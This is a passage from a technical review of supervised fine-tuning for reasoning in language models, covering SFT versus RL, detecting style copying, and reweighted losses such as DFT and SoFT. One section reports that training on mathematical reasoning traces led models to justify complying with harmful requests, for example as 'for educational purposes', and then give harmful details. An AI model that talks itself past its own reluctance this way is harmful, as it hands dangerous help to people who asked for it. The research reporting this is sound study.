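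The researchers blame compounding errors. They tested this on chains of 5 to 15 simple calculations, which need no knowledge of mathematical methods. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 3,600 tokens per problem, up from 600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. Accuracy gradually recovered with more data.

Some of the early dip may come from small batches rather than the shortage of traces. Luo and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, but each training step averaged over 8 examples in the smallest dataset and 128 in the largest, and smaller batches make noisier updates. Ren and colleagues saw a dip even with a fixed batch size, which suggests that batch size is not the only cause.

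The harm from SFT on too few traces could also persist through later RL. When Luo and colleagues followed SFT with RL, models trained on 8,000 traces remained behind models that had skipped SFT. Models trained on 128,000 traces improved faster and finished higher, even the 0.5-billion-parameter model, whose score SFT had lowered.

### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Comparisons between SFT and RL usually use the same problems for both, but they aren't quite fair because RL learns from several attempts at each problem, while SFT typically gets one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with both methods, then gradually gave SFT more of what RL had.

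With one correct solution per problem, SFT matched RL in mathematics but fell behind on twelve tests of general reasoning. Limiting the data to the roughly 10,000 problems that RL had solved helped somewhat. The researchers then gave SFT as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in total, which nearly closed the gap. When they added about 98,000 wrong attempts to match everything RL had seen, SFT did about as well as RL, or better. They report that a separate experiment ruled out extra computation as the explanation.

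The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, SFT generalised better when the solutions came from the RL-trained version of the student than when they came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture of 70% from the RL-trained student and 30% from Qwen3-14B was best. With the full 138,000 attempts, a 90–10 mixture generalised better than RL.

This is good evidence that SFT's poor results come partly from a shortage of data, but it does not show that RL is unnecessary. Most of the best training data came from a model that had already been through RL, so SFT may have been passing on what RL had found, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Ren and colleagues avoid this complication in their comparison. With the same problems and number of training steps, SFT on Qwen3-32B's traces beat RL on all five reasoning tests and had mixed results elsewhere. They warn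 that the two runs used different amounts of computation and that RL is sensitive to its setup.

Formatting may explain part of the gap in generalisation between RL and SFT. On MMLU-Pro, a general reasoning benchmark with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. Guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model had probably stopped giving its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

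Hou and colleagues think that more solutions help because they include rare methods. They had a language model label the method in each solution and found that larger datasets covered more of the uncommon methods, which the trained models then used more often on new tasks. But they counted a method as covered once it appeared 100 times, and with eight times as much data, more methods will reach that count even if the proportions of methods stay the same.

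They also prove a result for a much simplified network. Each question has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different methods, and each method has its own clue in the question. At test time only one clue appears. If $p$ is the share of training solutions that use the matching method, then for large $K$ the SFT model

- almost always succeeds if $p \ge 1/\ln K$, and
- succeeds at most half the time if $p \le 1/K$.

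RL succeeds either way, because the reward counts every correct answer equally, so the model learns all the clues. If the theorem is taken literally with 100 methods, a method would need about 22% of the solutions to be safely learned, and below 1% it would be at risk of not being learned. At most four methods can have 22% each. Collecting more solutions from the same teacher does not change these shares on average, so the theorem supports varying the data more than it supports adding to it.

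### Better reasoning, weaker refusals

Some of the habits that carry over from mathematics are unwanted. Ren and colleagues tested three of their models on harmful requests and found that training on mathematical traces made all three much more likely to comply. Training on the same solutions without the traces increased compliance far less, so most of the change can't be due to the mathematics or to fine-tuning in general.

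Before training, the models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, justify helping, for example by saying the request might be "for educational purposes", and then give harmful details with caveats. The researchers used a set of rules to detect this self-justification and found it in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them.

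They suggest that the model has learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that its own reluctance to answer becomes another obstacle. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Longer responses have more room for self-justifying phrases, and although these phrases and harmful answers increased together during training, something else could have caused both. The students were also base models, without the safety training that developers give finished assistants.

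### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

Most of these experiments trained Qwen models on mathematics. The main exceptions are Chu and colleagues' experiments with games, Ren and colleagues' use of programming traces, and a few Llama, Gemma, Olmo, InternLM and Granite models. Yu and colleagues warn that many findings about SFT for reasoning are correlations with several possible causes. For example, longer traces often come from a different teacher and cover harder problems.

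| Condition | Effect on generalisation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several passes through long traces instead of one | Helps, often after an early dip | Strong for mathematics; several model families |
| Fewer examples, repeated more often, for the same number of steps | Helps until the model has memorised them, then may hurt | Good, but part of the gain is learning to finish answers |
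| High, constant learning rate for 16 passes | Hurts, even in mathematics | Limited; one model |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | Hurts | Moderate; three models, but the writer changed along with the quality |
| Long traces instead of final solutions alone | Helps reasoning, weakens refusals and sometimes instruction following | Good; three models with the same problems and solutions |
| A more capable student | Helps | Strong; two teams, though size and pretraining are hard to separate |
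| Several solutions per problem | Helps | Moderate; two Qwen models, and format affects some scores |
| Mixing solutions from the student's RL-trained version and a stronger model | Helps somewhat | Limited; two Qwen models, and it requires RL first |
| Varied prompts and rules | Helps the model follow changed instructions | Moderate; mostly games and puzzles |

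## How can style copying be detected and reduced?

A student model's score can rise because it has learned to do a task or only because it has learned to write like its teacher. Developers can get partial evidence of which happened by altering the problems, scoring answers carefully, sampling repeatedly and checking the student against the teacher's probabilities. Researchers have also proposed many ways to reduce copying by changing the demonstrations or the loss, but some compared their methods with badly trained SFT models.

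### Altering the problems

A student model that can solve a problem should usually still solve it after small changes. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing values or inserting a clause could lower accuracy by more than 60%. In 2025, MATH-Perturb extended the approach to harder problems, which people rewrote by hand.

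Later models handle the simpler changes much better. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems in their original and modified forms. When it reasoned in ordinary language, its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, and it solved the original but missed the modified version for 1.8% of the problems.

Newer tests change more than names and numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites the story around a calculation. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one number in a problem, gives the original answer and asks for the hidden number. "Pens cost 3 dollars each. What do 4 pens cost?" could become "4 pens cost 12 dollars. What does each pen cost?" A model that multiplies whenever a problem contains "each" would answer 48.

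New numbers can also make a problem harder, since sharing 13 pens among 4 friends takes more work than sharing 12. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) avoids this by changing only how a problem is presented. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes the numbers, recalculates the answer and discards doubtful variants. It starts from problems that the model has already solved. If the model solves each problem 80% of the time, its accuracy on those problems will drop from 100% to about 80% on a second try, even if the numbers stay the same. Testers therefore need to rerun the original problems too.

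Developers can test the student on both the original and altered problems before and after fine-tuning, as Gu and colleagues did when they renamed an agent's tools. If a gain disappears on the altered problems, it depended on something the alteration removed. If the gain remains, memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, but the student may still rely on some other cue. The test also can't show whether the base model already had the ability.

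### Controlling for format and length

Scoring the same stored responses with both a strict program and a lenient one, as Lyu did, shows how much of a gain comes from format. However, the lenient program may pick out a correct number when the response gives a different final answer.

Length is harder to control for. Reporting the share of finished answers alongside accuracy shows whether a student gained points by learning to finish, as Kopiczko and colleagues' students did. Limiting the student to its base model's output length would be too strict, because it would also remove gains from useful checking. Testing the student and its base model at several length limits would show whether the student does better with the same amount of text or only with more.

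Testing the same knowledge in different ways also helps. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that fine-tuning mostly damaged performance on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed comparatively stable. They suggest that multiple-choice versions of the writing tasks could help show whether a model has lost knowledge or has trouble expressing it.

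Measuring style directly is a poor substitute for any of these tests. Jing and colleagues compared how often fine-tuned models and their base model used each token. In one comparison, a method that limits parameter changes kept token frequencies closer to the base model's than their own method did, but preserved fewer of the base model's correct answers.

### Taking many samples

Comparing pass@$k$ before and after training can help distinguish new ability from elicitation of existing ability. According to Yu and colleagues, several such studies suggest that SFT can expand the set of problems a model can solve.

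The number of attempts limits what we can conclude from the test. If a base model fails 256 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 1.2% (3/256) at the usual 95% confidence level, so it might succeed if given a thousand attempts.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one with probability

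$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 0.23.$$

On a question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the correct answer 99% of the time. Repeated sampling is therefore most informative when a correct answer is hard to guess, as in programming, or when someone also checks the reasoning.

### Tracing sentences to the teacher

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a trained student model solve test problems. They then measured how probable each sentence in its answers was under the trained student, the student before training, and the teacher, giving all three models the same preceding text.

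Long sentences have tiny probabilities, so the researchers averaged over the tokens. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the score is

$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p_k\right).$$

They then sorted the sentences into four types.

- A shared sentence has nearly the same score under all three models, with no two scores more than 0.1 apart.
- A teacher sentence scores clearly higher under the teacher than under the original student.
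- A student sentence scores clearly higher under the original student than under the teacher.
- A boosted sentence has similar scores under the teacher and the original student, but a different and usually higher one under the trained student.

"Clearly higher" means higher by more than a set threshold. The researchers chose a threshold between 0.05 and 0.2 for each model and test to separate the types as cleanly as possible. With a threshold of 0.1, a sentence that scores 0.8 under the trained student, 0.7 under the teacher and 0.3 under the original student is a teacher sentence. If it scored 0.45 under the teacher and 0.4 under the original student instead, it would be a boosted sentence.

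The researchers applied this to two DeepSeek-R1 students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and to LIMO-v2, a larger model that other researchers had trained on only 800 examples. Each model answered every AIME 2024 problem 16 times and every GPQA Diamond question 8 times. On both tests, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start, where the models analysed the question and planned.

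In the two DeepSeek students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers on both tests, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers. In LIMO-v2, however, boosted sentences in the later parts of answers were more common when the answer was correct. Training can evidently strengthen both useful and harmful habits that a student already had.

These results show that students produce teacher-like text on new problems, but they don't show that this text causes the correct answers. The labels can also be misleading, because low scores from the original student may reflect its limited context instead of anything specific to the teacher's reasoning. After about 4,000 tokens, almost everything the 7-billion-parameter student wrote was labeled as teacher sentences. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its base model, which could not handle text much longer than that.

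As a check, they repeated the analysis with gpt-oss-120b in place of the real teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Teacher sentences then became the rarest type, so the method detects something specific to the teacher. However, it cannot separate style from ability, because "Wait, let me check that" could count as a teacher sentence whether or not a real check follows. The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not release.

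### Changing the demonstrations

Rewriting the teacher's demonstrations can remove phrasing unfamiliar to the student model while keeping the content. Huang and colleagues' student model gained 11 points on a programming test this way, and *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that style-preserving corrections also helped. Rewriting requires another round of text generation, and it can change the reasoning along with the style.

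Developers can also choose among existing solutions without rewriting them. An earlier method, GRAPE, picks the teacher response with the highest probability under the student model. Liu and colleagues did the reverse and picked the response with the most teacher sentences. The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher and student | Random choice | Most familiar (GRAPE) | Most teacher sentences |
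|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.9 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

The gains are modest, but they are evidence against a simple rule that familiar text is best. The students trained for five or six passes, which may have been enough to learn from text to which they initially assigned low probability. Counting teacher sentences also favours long responses, although in one experiment it worked better than choosing the longest response.

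The most direct way to get familiar text is to have the student model generate it. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt 100,000 problems four times each and kept about 140,000 correct solutions. Training on these raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9 to 24.0, while training on solutions from an existing dataset raised it to only 18.0. Kim and colleagues found a gain of only 0.8 points from a similar procedure.

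This method needs a reliable way to check answers, and it overrepresents easy problems. If the student attempts each problem four times, a problem it solves 90% of the time yields 3.6 correct solutions on average, while one it solves 10% of the time yields 0.4. A problem it solves once in 100 attempts has only about a 4% chance of appearing in the data. More attempts help with such problems, but problems the student never solves require a teacher, a hint or some other source of new information.

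Varying the format of the training data can keep a student model from relying on one surface pattern. Lv and colleagues reworded tool descriptions, and Li and colleagues mixed long and short solutions. Both methods improved results, but they may not protect against kinds of variation that the training data leaves out.

Using several teachers does not guarantee an improvement. Jing and colleagues trained students on 36,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi-K2.5 and other models. Ordinary SFT raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's combined score from 50.8 to 53.5, but lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's from 62.9 to 59.5. The larger student gained 4 points in science and lost almost 10 in mathematics. They did not test a single teacher for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether variety helped or hurt.

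### Dynamic fine-tuning

Changing the loss leaves the demonstrations as they are. Wu and colleagues' dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) is the reweighted SFT used in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*. If $p_t$ is the student's current probability for the demonstrated token at position $t$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t [p_t]\,\ln p_t$$

The brackets mean that training treats the weight as a constant when computing the parameter update. The upward push on a demonstrated token's logit, which is $1-p_t$ in ordinary SFT, becomes $p_t(1-p_t)$. This changes how the total push is divided among the tokens in the invented 200-token demonstration from earlier.

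| Tokens | Number | Probability | Share of push, SFT | Share of push, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 170 | 0.95 | 24% | 78% |
| Unfamiliar style | 25 | 0.05 | 66% | 12% |
| Decisive | 5 | 0.3 | 10% | 10% |

DFT suppresses most of the unfamiliar style here, but the decisive tokens' share of the total push does not grow. The push on those tokens falls from 3.5 to about 1.1, so the student would also learn them more slowly.

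Wu and colleagues trained five models on up to 100,000 worked solutions and averaged their scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT also raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average programming score from 57.8 to 62.3, while SFT left it almost unchanged. DFT requires changing one line of code and adds almost no computation.

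Some of the gain in mathematics may come from less random token choices. Wu and colleagues tested the models at a temperature of 1.0, which means sampling each token from the model's unadjusted probabilities. At that setting, a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes pick a bad token. *PriFT* (2026) found that DFT pushes the probability of tokens the pretrained model already favoured close to 1, which would reduce such errors even if the model reasoned no better. Testing at lower temperatures would help separate this effect from better reasoning.

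*PriFT* also found that DFT's token weights reinforce themselves. As the student's probability for a token falls, the token's weight shrinks, and the probability then falls further. The paper recommends computing the weights with a frozen copy of the pretrained model.

DFT did poorly on the factual questions in Natural Questions, lowering accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1% while SFT raised it to 36.6%. Across eight models and 27 benchmarks, *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that giving unlikely tokens less weight worked better where the model was already strong, while ordinary SFT worked better where the model was weak. In between, neither was consistently better. In controlled tests on synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT could do better than SFT when the examples were too few for their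 difficulty, but struggled to fit highly complex data.

### Soft targets

SoFT, which Jing and colleagues introduced in September 2026, replaces ordinary SFT's target of certainty with a less extreme one. If the starting model gives token $v$ the probability $p_0(v)$, the target $q$ for a demonstrated token $y$ is

$$q(y)=\max\{p_0(y),\,\tau\}, \qquad q(v)=p_0(v)\,\frac{1-q(y)}{1-p_0(y)} \quad \text{for } v \neq y.$$

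The demonstrated token gets at least the minimum probability $\tau$, and the alternatives share the rest in their original proportions. Suppose the demonstration has "calculate" and the starting model gives "calculate" 0.1, "determine" 0.6 and all other words 0.3. With $\tau = 0.7$, the targets are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The student learns the demonstrated word, and "determine" remains the most likely alternative. If the starting model already gives the demonstrated token more than $\tau$, the targets are the starting model's own probabilities.

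The researchers set $\tau$ separately for each demonstration so that training starts with a given fraction of ordinary SFT's push. They chose this fraction for each subject area using validation data. The table shows the geometric mean of eight test scores, which a single very low score pulls down sharply.

| Student and tasks | Before | SFT | DFT | SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reasoning | 50.8 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
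| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 62.9 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, agent tasks | 30.1 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 36.9 |

The largest gain was in customer service, where the agent's score on tasks from unfamiliar domains rose from 20.7 to 48.3 with SoFT and to 32.0 with SFT. On tasks in a computer terminal, however, SFT raised the score from 7.3 to 16.0 and SoFT raised it only to 9.3. Staying close to the starting model may be a disadvantage when a task requires unfamiliar behaviour.

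The scoring also makes SoFT's advantage hard to interpret. A model got four attempts at each question, at different temperatures, and was marked correct if any attempt was right. On a yes-or-no question, four random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. BoolQ, one of the tests, consists entirely of yes-or-no questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8 on it before training and 94.4 after SoFT. A method that preserves alternatives may produce more varied answers, which could raise its score under this rule without making any single attempt more accurate.

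SoFT needs the starting model's probabilities for all the training text, but not the teacher's probabilities or new attempts from the student. To save memory, the researchers stored separate probabilities for only the 32 most likely tokens at each position and the demonstrated token, and grouped the rest. They trained with each method for only one pass over the data, though, and ordinary SFT on long traces often does badly until it has had several passes.

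### Weighting by the student's own success

RASFT, from June 2026, relies less on a demonstration when the student can already solve the problem. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, have the student attempt selected problems during training, keep its correct solutions and add them to the expert's. If the student succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the expert's solution gets the weight

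$$w_e = w_{\min} + (1-s)(w_{\max}-w_{\min}).$$

The method gives each correct solution by the student a fixed weight, then scales the weights for each problem to add up to 1. Suppose that fixed weight is 1, and the weight of the expert's solution can range from 0.5 to 1.5. If the student solves a problem in two of three attempts, the expert's solution has a weight of 0.83 out of 2.83, or 29% of the total. If the student solves it only once, the expert's share is 54%.

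If the student never solves a problem, the expert's solution is the only one and gets 100% of the weight, whatever the maximum weight. So RASFT cannot give extra emphasis to the problems the student finds hardest. It also multiplies each token's weight by the token's current probability, as DFT does, and by a factor that limits movement away from the starting model. On problems the student never solves, RASFT is therefore close to DFT.

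| Student and tasks | SFT | DFT | RASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 13.5 | 24.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 19.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, programming | 58.7 | 63.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 21.7 | 24.2 | 31.6 |

Most of the gain over SFT in mathematics came from the DFT component. When Miao and colleagues combined their method with ordinary SFT instead of DFT, the smaller mathematics model's score rose only from 13.5 to 14.4. Removing the student's own attempts from the full method lowered the model's score from 27.7 to 25.1.

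More attempts per problem did not reliably help. The same student scored 27.7 with three attempts, 29.3 with five, 27.0 with seven and 26.4 with nine. This range is as large as the benefit the researchers attribute to using the student's attempts, so the size of that benefit is uncertain. RASFT also needs an automatic way to check answers, and it uses more compute than methods that use only fixed demonstrations because it has to generate the attempts.

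### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it token by token. At each position, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For a prompt $x$ and a student's answer $\hat y$, Joshi and colleagues write the loss as

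$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher and $p_\theta$ the student. If the student makes an algebra mistake, the teacher can raise the probability of a correction at that exact point. An ordinary demonstration would probably never contain that mistake.

The student also learns from wrong answers here, whereas the sampling method discards them. But the teacher scores only the paths the student takes. If the student never begins a promising approach, the teacher can only make the first step of that approach more likely, one token at a time. The student must also generate text throughout training, and the teacher must supply probabilities for it.

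In a variant called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with a demonstration in its prompt, rather than a stronger model. Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with ordinary SFT on Qwen2.5-7B. They chose the settings for each method based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in general ability.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss elsewhere |
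|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool calls | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT was clearly better only on the bar exam, although it also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. The tool test has just 97 examples, and the researchers used them both to choose settings and to report results. These figures measure learning and forgetting, so they are only indirect evidence of whether SDFT reduces style copying.

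### Is ordinary SFT getting a fair comparison?

Well-chosen settings can remove much of the apparent advantage of a new method. On the tool task, Joshi and colleagues found that a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered SFT's score on the new task by only 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 more points of general ability. A developer who looked only at the new task would have chosen the more damaging settings. A simple search found good settings after testing 4 of the 21 combinations, although on the bar exam the settings it found scored 2.7 points below the best combination on the researchers' combined measure.

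Software errors can also weaken the comparison. Yu and colleagues note in their survey that bugs explained some reported gains over SFT followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced these gains to two bugs in widely used training software.

Training programs often split a batch into pieces that fit in memory and add up the resulting updates. When part of the computation ran on the main processor, one bug discarded the updates from every piece except the first. The other bug averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, so a token in a 100-token piece counted nine times as much as one in a 900-token piece. The table shows how fixing the bugs changed the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six tests.

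| SFT training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Only the averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| Only the discarded updates fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Different training software | 53.8 |

The bug that discarded updates affected only the SFT baseline, because the rival methods, which mix SFT and RL in various ways, did not use the faulty software. After the fixes, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method. The mixed method still led on three tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. The original SFT baseline for that method had poor settings, including a learning rate ten times lower, which reduced its score by 5.5 points.

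The discarded updates do not explain DFT's main results, because Wu and colleagues used different training software. A poorly chosen learning rate is harder to rule out, since they used one recommended rate for most of their models. Miao and colleagues likewise used a single rate for every method. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) provides stronger evidence for reweighting. Its more selective method did better than both SFT and DFT at all five learning rates tested, from 0.00001 to 0.0002. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly tests a competing method, SDFT, at five or six learning rates.

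Better demonstrations may matter more than a better loss. Limozin and colleagues' corrected SFT model, trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1, averages 57.1 on versions of five mathematics benchmarks. The same base model trained with DFT averages 37.2 on those benchmarks. The comparison is rough because Limozin and colleagues also allowed longer answers and used a lower temperature.
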